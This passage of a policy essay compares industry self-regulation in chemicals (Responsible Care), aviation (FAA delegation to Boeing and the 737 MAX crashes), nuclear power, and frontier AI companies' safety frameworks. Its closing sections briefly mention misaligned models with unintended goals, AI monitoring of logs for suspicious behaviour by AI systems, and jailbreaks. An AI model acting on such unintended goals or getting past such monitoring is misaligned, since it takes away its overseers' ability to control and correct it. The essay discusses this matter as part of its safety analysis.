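| Members, actual | 1.59 | 1.19 | 0.57 |
| Members, estimate without the programme | 4.31 | 6.70 | 1.10 |
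| Members, estimate with the programme | 1.32 | 0.95 | 0.50 |

Members of Responsible Care had more accidents than non-members. But according to the model's estimates, the programme prevented 69 per cent of the accidents members would otherwise have had, reducing the rate from 4.31 to 1.32 per 100 plants a year.

This figure is uncertain. It is significant only at the 10 per cent level, a looser standard than researchers usually prefer, and the effect on fatal accidents was not significant at all. The whole benefit depends on the model's estimate that members would otherwise have had nearly four times as many accidents as non-members did. The model's estimates in the table are also inconsistent. Members would have had 6.70 accidents related to process safety or the codes but only 4.31 accidents altogether, which is impossible because the first group is a subset of the second. The two figures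 come from separate calculations, and at least one must be very inaccurate.

The instrumental variable raises another doubt. In Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's data, companies with a higher share of hazardous air pollutants were more likely to be members. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2017), in *The Effects of Third Party Certification on Voluntary Self-Regulation of Accidents*, modelled membership with a somewhat different set of company characteristics and found that such companies were less likely to be members. This weakens the accident study's explanation of why these companies joined, but does not refute the study. The programme probably reduced accidents, but the evidence does not allow a precise estimate of how much.

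### Who pays for an accident, and who breathes the fumes

The programme may have prevented accidents, but it failed on pollution, even though the same executives signed both promises. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran attribute the difference to what each promise cost and who benefited from it.

An explosion destroys a company's property, stops its production, and exposes it to lawsuits and higher insurance premiums. The researchers used an estimate of $26 million in property damage per accident. At that cost, preventing three accidents a year per 100 plants would save the average plant about $780,000 a year, before counting injuries. Most of the harm from routine emissions, however, falls on people outside the plant. Several of the chemicals in the federal database were unregulated, so a company might save nothing by emitting less of them.

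Making a plant safer also often costs less than cutting its emissions. Managers can often improve safety by paying attention and correcting errors, and workers have a strong reason to help because they are the ones who get hurt. Cutting emissions usually means buying equipment or redesigning the process. Responsible Care required chief executives to sign annual reports, plants to audit their own safety, and executives whose companies lagged to face other executives at regional meetings. These measures could remind an inattentive manager of a danger that was already expensive to the company, but they were much less likely to persuade a manager to buy a costly filter for the neighbours' benefit.

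A code can be useful even when preventing such accidents would save companies money, because companies can neglect their own interests. Serious accidents are rare at any one plant, and managers under pressure to cut costs can ignore a rare danger for years. King and Lenox add that a trade association is protecting its members' reputation, which pollution harms only if people notice and object. The association can therefore help its members by changing what people think of them, whereas publicity cannot restore the fish in an overfished bay.

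### Outside auditors

By the late 1990s some industry leaders were publicly calling the programme's performance disappointing. In October 2002 the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* reported on Lenox's research. Replying for the association, Yosie said it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system. It had also added a compulsory security programme with outside verification. In 2005 the association made independent certification compulsory for all participants, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*.

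Certification addresses the complaint that members assessed their own compliance. It raises the chance of exposure, *q*, but does less to raise the penalty, *F*, unless the association is willing to expel a company that fails. An auditor can also confirm that a company has a management system and follows it, but this does not show that the company's emissions have fallen.

The evidence that Responsible Care was weak before certification is stronger than the evidence on what certification changed. All the pollution and accident estimates above use data from 2001 or earlier, before outside auditors arrived, so they don't show how well the certified version works. A before-and-after comparison would also have to account for the new management system and security rules that members received shortly before certification became compulsory. The selection problem remains, because in Li and colleagues'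 model, publicly traded companies with many plants and high emissions were still the most likely to belong.

### What defenders of voluntary codes can claim

Defenders of voluntary codes argue that formal penalties matter less than economists suppose, because companies copy their peers, executives dislike being shown up by other executives, and engineers who meet regularly exchange useful methods. Over time a code may also change what managers regard as normal. Under Responsible Care, for example, companies were supposed to pay attention to their products even after those products left the factory. A trade association can also introduce such a code in many countries without waiting for their legislatures.

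Despite its problems, the accident study is the best support for this view, because the programme had no fines or inspectors when the number of accidents fell. The pollution studies count against it, because members also had peer pressure and shared know-how on emissions, through the same meetings and executives, but improved no faster than companies that had neither.

Comparing members with non-members would miss the benefit of Responsible Care if the code raised expectations for the whole industry and led non-members to clean up as well. Non-members did improve faster after 1990, and King and Lenox suggest this may be because the programme drew attention to companies outside it. But other pressures on the industry were growing at the same time, and Lenox told the Duke Chronicle that the industry's progress came mainly from public pressure and more efficient production. If the code did help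 by drawing attention to companies that had refused to sign, it also sheltered those that had signed.

Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* provides evidence of a different benefit. An accident at one chemical company harmed others more after a major crisis in the industry, then less after Responsible Care began. Reducing this harm was one of the programme's stated aims and a success for the companies, but it also has a drawback for everyone else. Companies protected from the consequences of a rival's accident have less reason to care how the rival runs its plants. Nuclear operators, by contrast, police each other partly because an accident at one plant hurts them all.

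In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King later described what the more effective programmes in various industries share. They rely on campaign groups or the threat of state regulation to discipline members, have clear and impartial checks, often by third parties, and give members a forum for changing the rules. Before 2002, Responsible Care had many forums and some outside pressure, but no impartial checks. King adds that, according to a federal report, his research with Lenox directly helped the programme improve.

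King and Lenox concluded in 2000 that an industry code may need penalties from "informed outsiders". The outsiders could be a government agency, an independent certifier, or journalists and campaigners who publish each company's record. They must be independent so that companies cannot use the penalties against competitors, and informed so that they can tell good performers from bad ones. Keeping them informed may be the harder part. Researchers could test Responsible Care only because federal law made chemical plants report their emissions and serious accidents, whether or not they belonged to the programme. King and Lenox thought a similar study would be almost impossible in many other industries.

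## Aircraft: a regulator that lets manufacturers approve their own work

American chemical companies wrote Responsible Care and for years judged their own compliance with it. American aircraft makers have to meet federal safety rules, but the makers' own employees judge compliance with most of them. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation, authorises those employees to act on its behalf. Airlines achieved an excellent safety record with aircraft that went through this process, but the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed twice within five months, also went through it.

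### How employees come to act for the regulator

The FAA certifies an airliner's design, then the production system, and finally each finished aircraft, which needs an airworthiness certificate before an airline can fly it. The agency has too few specialists to check all this work, and the manufacturer's engineers usually understand their systems best. Congress has therefore let the FAA delegate for more than 50 years, as the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) explained in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*. In 2018 four American manufacturers approved about 94 per cent of the certification work on their own aircraft.

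Most other countries' aviation authorities also delegate. After the crashes, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a group of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities, examined how the FAA had approved the MAX. Its report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), concluded that even extensive delegation need not compromise safety if the regulator stays closely involved.

The FAA used to appoint individual engineers to act for it. Many of them worked for the manufacturers, and each had a contact at the agency who supervised the work. A rule issued in 2005, and fully in force from 2009, let the FAA authorise a whole company instead. The company then chose and managed the employees who acted for the agency. The FAA made the change so that its specialists would have fewer individual questions to answer.

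At Boeing, about 1,500 people worked in the authorised unit. The FAA office that oversaw them had 45 staff, including 24 engineers, roughly one for every 60 people in the unit. Those engineers also had to handle the approvals that the FAA had not delegated. An authorised employee with a doubt had to try to settle it inside Boeing first. He could contact the FAA's engineers directly only to clarify how to meet a documented requirement, and then had to give Boeing's unit a summary of the conversation.

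An engineer who had worked under both systems told *The Seattle Times* that under the old one, "we knew we'd lose our livelihood" for not making the decisions the FAA would have made. He thought the new system lacked this check.

### What the FAA did not know about the 737 MAX

Boeing developed the MAX to compete with a new Airbus model. The MAX's larger engines changed how it handled in some conditions, so Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). MCAS could push the nose down by moving a surface on the tail, without any command from the pilots. The aircraft carried two sensors that measured the angle at which the wings met the air, but MCAS relied on only one at a time.

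Boeing also wanted pilots of older 737s to be able to fly the MAX without training in a simulator. If the FAA treated MCAS as an important new feature, it might require that training and examine the software more closely. The House committee reconstructed what Boeing's staff knew and how much of it they passed on:

| Date | At Boeing | At the FAA |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | A test pilot in a simulator takes more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activates wrongly, and finds the result "catastrophic" | Four authorised employees later know of the test, but there is no evidence that any of them told the FAA |
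| 2013 | Staff plan to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an older system, and an authorised employee agrees | No evidence that the employee told the FAA |
| 2015 | An authorised employee asks whether one faulty sensor could trigger MCAS | Not told |
| March 2016 | Managers approve a more powerful version for low speeds | Test pilots know, but the offices for pilot training and for overseeing Boeing do not |
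| June 2016 | An authorised employee asks whether pilots could cope if MCAS activated repeatedly | Not told |
| 2017 | An authorised employee knows that a warning of disagreement between the sensors does not work on most MAX aircraft | Not told |

Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond to such a fault within four seconds, so the 2012 test should have alarmed anyone who saw it. But no rule required Boeing to report the result. Within hours of approving the stronger MCAS in 2016, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove the system from the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed did not know that Boeing had changed the software.

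Meanwhile the FAA was delegating more of the certification work to Boeing, from 28 of 87 tasks (32 per cent) in 2013 to 79 of 91 (87 per cent) by November 2016. The system was supposed to leave familiar, low-risk designs to the company and novel or critical ones to the FAA. But the technical review found that the FAA at first kept responsibility for the safety documents covering MCAS and later delegated those too. Boeing's engineers did not consider MCAS novel, partly because a military tanker already used a version of it. They had analysed its safety only at high speeds, and the reviewers found no documented analysis of the later, stronger versions, including the one that went into service.

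The reviewers believed the FAA would probably have obtained a safer design if it had been involved. They are probably right, since a specialist who saw such powerful software depending on a single sensor would have had an obvious reason to object. But keeping the work at the FAA would not have guaranteed a safer design. Its own test pilots knew about the stronger version of the software and did not tell the colleagues who needed to know.

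### Two crashes

In October 2018 a mechanic in Indonesia fitted a refurbished sensor to a Lion Air 737 MAX. The sensor gave false readings on the next flight, and MCAS began pushing the nose down. A third pilot, who happened to be travelling in the cockpit, told the crew which switches would cut power to the system. They landed safely in Jakarta, but the captain did not mention the switches in the maintenance log.

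A different crew took off in the same aircraft the next day. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and after 13 minutes the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA then ordered a change to the flight manual on how to handle such a fault, but let the MAX keep flying. On 10 March 2019 another false sensor reading triggered MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight. The plane crashed six minutes after take-off and killed 157 people, bringing the total to 346. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had already done so.

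### Working for the FAA on Boeing's payroll

In 2016 Boeing surveyed its authorised employees. Of those who answered, 39 per cent perceived "undue pressure" and 29 per cent worried about what would happen if they reported it. People with a grievance may have been more likely to answer, and two senior managers on the MAX told the House committee that they did not consider pressure a significant problem. But the technical review also found signs of pressure, and the FAA had demanded a correction because of what it heard in its own interviews at Boeing.

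The pressure explains only part of the silence. Several authorised employees raised the right questions with colleagues, who explained them away. In the 2016 case Boeing made small adjustments to MCAS and found "No real requirement violation". The employees' formal job was to judge whether the design complied with the rules, which did not cover everything that could go wrong. Boeing and the FAA both suggested afterwards that the MAX had been properly certified. If so, the process could approve a dangerous aircraft even when everyone followed it.

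Companies that abused their authority faced little punishment. In 2015 Boeing settled a group of FAA cases, some of which involved authorised employees who had represented Boeing's interests instead of the agency's. It paid $12 million and risked another $24 million if it broke the agreement. Even the full $36 million was less than 0.05 per cent of Boeing's gross profit over the years when most of the violations occurred, which was more than $80 billion. The FAA could also remove an individual's authority, but it rarely did, and one removal took more than three years.

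Republicans on the committee called the House report, which Democratic staff wrote, "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. Its language is harsher than the technical review's, but both contain the same three criticisms of the FAA: it delegated too much of the work on MCAS, had too few experienced engineers and knew too little about the software.

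The House report also accuses the FAA of regulatory capture. It describes managers who sided with Boeing against their own specialists over the MAX's rudder cables and the 787's lightning protection. In a survey of the FAA's safety staff, 54 per cent of respondents in the aircraft certification service thought the agency did not delegate appropriately. Only a quarter of the safety staff responded, so the true figure could be quite different.

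### The 2020 law and the missing bolts

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which addressed many of these failures. The FAA must now approve each person a manufacturer chooses for its authorised unit, and those people can speak to the agency freely. Managers who interfere with them face fines. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about any system that can move the flight controls without the pilot's command. The FAA may not delegate safety findings on a critical new design feature until it has checked the assumptions about how pilots will react.

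The Act set up an expert panel to examine the safety culture of companies with delegated authority. In February 2024 the panel reported a "disconnect" at Boeing between senior managers and other employees on safety. Boeing had reorganised its authorised unit, which gave managers fewer opportunities to interfere. The Act had given authorised employees a way to contact the regulator. But Boeing still paid them, and managers could still punish them through pay or by moving them up the list for layoffs.

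On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel covering an unused exit, blew off an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX in flight. Nobody died. Investigators found that factory workers had removed the plug to allow a repair and that the aircraft had left the factory without the four bolts that should have held the plug in place.

This failure is weaker evidence against delegation than it may seem. In 2019, the FAA took over the final approval of every new MAX (Funk 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*). The FAA itself had therefore certified the Alaska aircraft as airworthy, and its inspectors had not noticed the missing bolts either. The cabin wall hid the place where the bolts belonged, so only someone who watched the repair or checked its paperwork was likely to notice they were missing.

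After the accident, the FAA limited MAX production to 38 aircraft a month. It later sought $3.1 million in fines over the accident and other alleged violations, according to Value the Markets' *FAA restores Boeing's ability to certify Max jets for flight*. The FAA then gradually returned Boeing's authority to certify finished aircraft. From 29 September 2025, it let Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for some MAX and 787 aircraft in alternate weeks, while government inspectors issued them in the other weeks (FAA, 2025). On 20 July 2026, Boeing regained the authority for all MAX and 787 aircraft. By that summer, the FAA had also raised the monthly limit on MAX production to 47.

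The FAA justified the full return by saying that Boeing's inspectors and its own had reported similar findings. This was a sensible test, but Boeing knew that the FAA was comparing the results, and similar findings do not show that either group would catch a hidden defect. Bryan Bedford, the head of the FAA, argued that government inspectors could now spend more time looking for faults earlier in production. Someone could have caught the missing bolts at that stage, so the exchange is worthwhile if the inspectors do move there.

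Boeing's regained authority covers finished aircraft, and the FAA has been more careful with designs. When it approved a smaller version, the MAX 7, in August, the FAA (2026) said it had done or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, pilots' reactions and other safety-critical matters. It approved the largest version, the MAX 10, in October, according to OPB's *FAA clears the way for airlines* (2026). *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle* (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026) reported that in late November Boeing still needed to pass an FAA audit before it could deliver aircraft from a new 737 production line. The Transportation Department's inspector general has opened an audit of how the FAA oversees manufacturers and their suppliers, according to Focal News' *FAA's Oversight of Boeing Under New Scrutiny as Inspector General Opens Audit* (2026).

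### Reporting mistakes without punishment

The same industry has been much more successful at sharing information. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but nobody warned TWA's. A few years later, the nuclear industry similarly failed to pass on the lesson of the stuck valve at Davis-Besse.

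The FAA set up a confidential reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. Since 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish them, has collected the reports for the FAA. Pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers describe what went wrong. NASA's analysts remove the names, send the reporter a receipt, and issue warnings about hazards they find.

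The receipt is valuable if the FAA learns of the mistake from another source. The agency can still record a violation, but it will not fine the reporter or suspend the licence if these conditions hold:

- The reporter sent the report within 10 days.
- The violation was inadvertent.
- It involved no crime or accident, and did not show that the person was unfit to hold the licence.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years.

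The FAA thus waives penalties for honest mistakes to learn about them. It still penalizes deliberate violations, which people are unlikely to report anyway.

Airlines, manufacturers, unions and government agencies formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team in the late 1990s. Its members studied past accidents, worked out which measures would have prevented the most deaths, and agreed to adopt them without waiting for new rules. One was equipment that warns pilots of rising ground. Later the team used data from routine flights to look for dangers before they caused a crash. Simpson and colleagues consider such industry groups key to the improvement in aviation safety.

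The team and the FAA claim that the risk of dying on an American commercial flight fell by 83 per cent between 1998 and 2008. Flying did become much safer, but partly because airlines were replacing old aircraft and the FAA was issuing new rules. If the risk had been falling by 6 per cent a year anyway (an invented figure), it would have dropped by 46 per cent over the decade without the team. Several terrible crashes in the mid-1990s also made the starting point unusually bad. Fatal accidents are so rare that one crash can change the figures a great deal, and a commuter aircraft crash near Buffalo killed 50 people in February 2009, just after the period the claim covers.

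The improvement nevertheless lasted. US airlines had only one passenger death from 2010 to 2018, according to the House committee. FAA officials cited this record even after the MAX crashes, which it excludes because both airlines were foreign. The committee thought this success had made Boeing and the FAA complacent.

### Why reports worked better than approvals

A pilot who reports a mistake gains protection, and the report does the airline little harm. But an authorised employee who refuses an approval can delay a programme worth billions of dollars to his employer. Airlines also have good reason to share safety information, since a crash frightens passengers on every airline, whereas Boeing was hurrying to compete with Airbus and had a commercial reason to play down MCAS.

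Reporting also works when most people stay silent. Suppose 20 crews encounter the same confusing instruction and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent. But if one authorised employee has to approve a design, the outcome may depend on that person's judgement and courage.

But a reporting system can prevent deaths only if a hazard causes several non-fatal incidents before a fatal one. The Lion Air crew that survived an MCAS activation did so only the day before the crash, so a reporting scheme probably could not have produced a warning in time. Even when reports reveal a hazard, the regulator has to decide whether to ground the aircraft. The FAA still had to make that decision about the MAX in November 2018, when it already knew the plane had a serious problem.

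Regulators therefore need some form of approval as well as reports. Delegating approval to manufacturers did not fail everywhere, and most of the aircraft behind the safety record of the 2010s had gone through some version of it. It failed most seriously where a design was new, the company was in a hurry, and the FAA could no longer check the answers it received.

### Promoting an industry while restraining it

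An agency can come under similar pressure without delegating anything, if its own job includes helping the industry grow. Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission in 1946, and by the 1950s it was both promoting and regulating civilian nuclear power. By the early 1970s critics, including some of its own scientists, were accusing it of playing down doubts about whether emergency cooling systems would work. The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 abolished the agency. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over safety, and a separate agency, later absorbed into the Department of Energy, took over research and development.

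The FAA's founding law likewise told it to promote civil aviation and keep it safe. After a ValuJet airliner crashed in Florida in May 1996, killing 110 people, Congress made safety the agency's overriding duty and removed most of the language about promotion. The offshore drilling regulator had a different conflict of interest, because it leased the seabed and collected the government's royalties while enforcing safety. The government split these jobs among three bodies after the Deepwater Horizon disaster in 2010.

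Separating regulation from promotion removes one reason for leniency, but the 737 MAX case shows that others can remain. Two decades after Congress changed the FAA's mandate, the agency's managers were still overruling their own specialists in Boeing's favour. The new wording of the law did not change the managers' dependence on Boeing's expertise or stop them from constantly hearing about its deadlines.

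The United States has recently moved partway back towards combining the two roles. In 2024 Congress told the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear power. On 23 May 2025 President Trump ordered the commission to weigh nuclear power's benefits to the economy and national security alongside safety. He also told it to rewrite its regulations, reconsider its assumptions about the harm from low doses of radiation, and decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months.

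Supporters of the order make the serious argument that a regulator blamed only for accidents has little reason to consider the harm done by withholding approval. If it delays a reactor for years, a power company may burn coal or gas instead, and nobody will blame the regulator for the deaths the pollution causes.

The objection is that the benefits are easy to see, while the risk has to be estimated. Suppose a reactor would bring benefits worth $1 billion, and a severe accident would cost $100 billion. The reactor is then worth building if the chance of such an accident over its lifetime is below 1 per cent. If honest estimates range from 0.1 to 2 per cent, the decision depends on which one the NRC chooses, and an agency with orders to expand nuclear power has a reason to choose a low one. Congress could instead leave the safety limit to the NRC and ask another body to report on what delays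 cost.

In June 2025 Trump fired Christopher Hanson, an NRC commissioner, who said the president gave no cause. The NRC cut its routine inspections in 2026, and it will find it harder to convince the public that the cuts are safe if its commissioners can be fired without explanation.

A second order signed on the same day bypassed the NRC by directing the Department of Energy to approve test reactors itself under the pilot programme for new reactor companies. For those reactors, the department responsible for developing nuclear power also decides whether they are safe enough to run, an arrangement close to the one Congress abolished in 1974.

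## AI companies' limits on their own models

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) that the government regulate advanced AI much as the FAA regulates aircraft. Outside testers would check the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block a release. Congress has passed no such law, so the companies that build these models mostly decide, under their own rules, whether a model is safe enough to use or sell.

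Most leading frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, have published safety frameworks that tie dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. The company tests a model for a capability, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon. If the model crosses a set threshold, the company has to apply the safeguards or withhold the model. Some safeguards stop the model from answering dangerous requests. Others protect its weights, the numbers that make it work, because anyone who stole them could remove the restrictions.

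The 1976 NIH rules on recombinant DNA similarly required stronger containment for more hazardous experiments. But NIH wrote them for other laboratories and could take away the grants of those that broke them.

Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. At a summit in Seoul that month, 16 companies promised governments that they would publish frameworks. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds they had set.

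### One threshold, from test to decision

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, sets a threshold for automated research. If AI systems did most of the work of building better AI, all the other dangers might arrive before anyone was ready for them. The threshold is crossed if the company's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles, probably because AI is doing the research.

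Doubling means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that use it three times as efficiently, for a ninefold gain. At double the pace, the year's gain would be 81-fold (9 × 9). It must also be plausible that automation, rather than extra staff or computers, caused much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even faster progress.

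Anthropic's staff assess this from trends in test scores, surveys of their colleagues and other evidence, because no single test measures it. They write a risk report every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether to go ahead with development or release. They then report their decision to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that chooses some of the directors. The board and the trust have to approve the risk report only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models pose the risk anyway.

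In its August 2026 report, Anthropic estimated that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, read the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from Anthropic's private figures. In the example above, that would mean a 76-fold gain in a year instead of an 81-fold one, a difference probably too small for anyone to measure. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold.

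Anthropic had also just changed the definition. Since 8 July, a week before the date the report covers, a steady or slowing pace has not counted, even if progress would have been much slower without AI. If progress would otherwise have dropped to half its usual rate and AI brought it back to normal, AI would have doubled the pace, but the threshold would remain uncrossed. Anthropic's reason is that such a trend may simply continue, whereas the threshold is meant to catch progress that speeds itself up. The reasoning is sound, but Schelling advised attaching threats to visible acts, and this trigger is far from that, since the people applying it had to keep deciding what it meant.

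On 10 November Anthropic disclosed that it had met the threshold. The disclosure came in an amended prospectus, the document a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public. Anthropic based the decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". A day earlier, it had published an assessment that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Both statements can be true because the assessment covered only that model, while the disclosure concerned where the company's research is heading.

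Relying on forecasts makes sense here, because test scores rise only after the research behind them is finished. Anthropic admitted in an earlier amendment that it had noticed a past acceleration only afterwards. But outsiders cannot check the forecast. Zinner notes that the filing does not specify which future models Anthropic has in mind or how much acceleration it expects from them.

Crossing the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop anything. The company plans to pursue ambitious security research, log all critical work on its models, and have AI search the logs for suspicious behaviour by employees or other AI systems. It will examine its models for signs of unintended goals and submit its risk reports to at least one outside reviewer. It also planned to become better than outsiders at finding jailbreaks, which are ways of getting around a model's restrictions. Anthropic's *Frontier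 Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company reached this goal in October 2026, almost three months early, based on a comparison between an automated system and the results of its public reward programmes.

Anthropic's policy sets out much stronger measures for the industry as a whole, such as security good enough to keep even the most capable states from stealing a model. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

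### What happened to the promise to pause

The 2023 policy was firmer, requiring Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind. PC Gamer quoted that wording when the company dropped it. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

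| Version | Main changes |
|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Promises to pause training if safety measures fall behind |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Keeps the promise, but replaces fixed tests with a broader argument that a model is far from the threshold |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Adds thresholds, and drops a promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
| 2.2, May 2025 | No longer requires security that can withstand sophisticated insiders |
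| 3.0, February 2026 | Drops the promise to pause regardless of rivals, and adds risk reports and published safety goals |
| 3.1 to 3.4, April to July 2026 | Redefine the automated research threshold, and let the trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |

Some of the early loosening followed breaches of the rules. After the policy's first year, Anthropic published a review of its own compliance. The company had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, and the tests in one area were not designed to provide the safety margin the policy required. Anthropic judged that none of this had created much risk. Version 2.0 of the policy lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six and removed the fixed margin.

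These lapses were small, and chemical companies under Responsible Care kept their self-assessments confidential. Still, the company that missed the deadline itself decided that the deadline had been too tight.

The timing of the May 2025 change was more awkward, because Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard. Anthropic argued that the main danger at that level came from many people using a model without safeguards, and that the few employees able to steal one hardly affected the risk. This may well be right, but the argument would be easier to trust if Anthropic had made it a year earlier.

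In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund called the February 2026 rewrite of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy the most significant update so far. Anthropic (2026) presented it as building on what had worked and fixing what had not. An executive told TIME more bluntly, as quoted by Semafor, that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" while "competitors are blazing ahead". A board member wrote that the company preferred flexible responses to binding itself in advance.

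Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was meant to constrain the company's later choices, but it never bound the company very tightly. The board could always amend it, and a footnote in earlier versions allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival crossed a threshold without equivalent safeguards and thereby put the world at serious risk. Critics replied that employees had repeatedly described the policy to them as binding. The blogger thezvi reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now considered any AI company's safety promises worthless.

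Anthropic still promises to delay in two cases, both of which depend on its competitors. If it has or will soon have a model that crosses the automated research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay until it can make a strong case that the catastrophic risk is contained or, in the policy's words, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model is containing the risk, it will delay until it contains the risk at least as well as they do.

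In the game of the two laboratories, the worst result for a laboratory is to hold back while its rival rushes, and these conditions protect Anthropic from that. But neither promise applies in a close race with even one careless competitor, when the temptation to rush is strongest. Anthropic writes that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but it has not promised to.

Both promises also require evidence about what happens inside other companies, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack that evidence. Joliot-Curie faced a similar problem in 1939, when he did not believe that every laboratory would keep its results secret.

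Anthropic still promises that, whatever its rivals do, it will maintain or improve the protections it introduced in 2025 against people using its models to make chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic can keep selling its models with these protections in place, so they cost far less than a pause would.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, sets two capability levels. A model with "high" capability in a dangerous field needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with "critical" capability also needs them during development. An internal safety group makes recommendations, the company's leaders decide, and a committee of the board can reverse the decision. The revision also added an exception under which OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI wrote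 that it would first confirm that the risks had changed and announce the adjustment publicly, and that it would still keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses similar thresholds, called critical capability levels. In February 2025 the company warned that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. It revised the framework that September to extend safety reviews to some large-scale uses of advanced models inside the company, before customers have access.

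As written, OpenAI's rule is the firmest of the three because it still requires the company to have the safeguards for each level in place before it proceeds. Anthropic is more candid in its rule about what it will not do alone. The difference matters less than it seems because each company's own leaders decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, and each company has said publicly that its restraint may depend on its competitors.

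### Models that companies held back

AI companies have limited access to some of their models. Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the model had "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape". Limited access gave defenders a chance to repair flaws before attackers had a similar tool.

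Anthropic gave up general sales of Mythos Preview, but it later found a less expensive way to limit a model's use. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, its announcement of November 2026, describes two versions of the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. As at Asilomar, the developer can proceed if it adds enough containment. With Fable, Anthropic can sell the newer model to nearly everyone. Much of the remaining burden falls on legitimate researchers whose work Fable's safeguards block and who do not get approval for Mythos.

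OpenAI stopped the rollout of a new model on 28 September 2026 because of safety concerns, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said on television the next day that the company was pacing its progress, "which includes sometimes not training a model", and that it needed to be able to make confident claims about safety. The halt delayed any revenue from the model and gave competitors more time. It also came a day before AI executives met at the White House to sign a voluntary safety accord, when appearing cautious was more useful to the company than usual.

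Anthropic went further on 30 November by pausing the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). The pause is expensive for a company selling shares, because investors pay for expected growth. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei described the company's voluntary actions as first steps towards five principles he wants in law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace at the frontier.

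He hopes to formalise these steps over time, but for now the pause depends mostly on the company's word. When Anthropic last updated its policy page, on 2 December, the July text was still current, and it contains no such pause. A pause on general release also does not by itself limit a company's internal use of its models, which is where automated research takes place. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic judged that a misaligned model, one with goals its developers did not intend, was more likely to cause a catastrophe through use inside the company than through customers' use.

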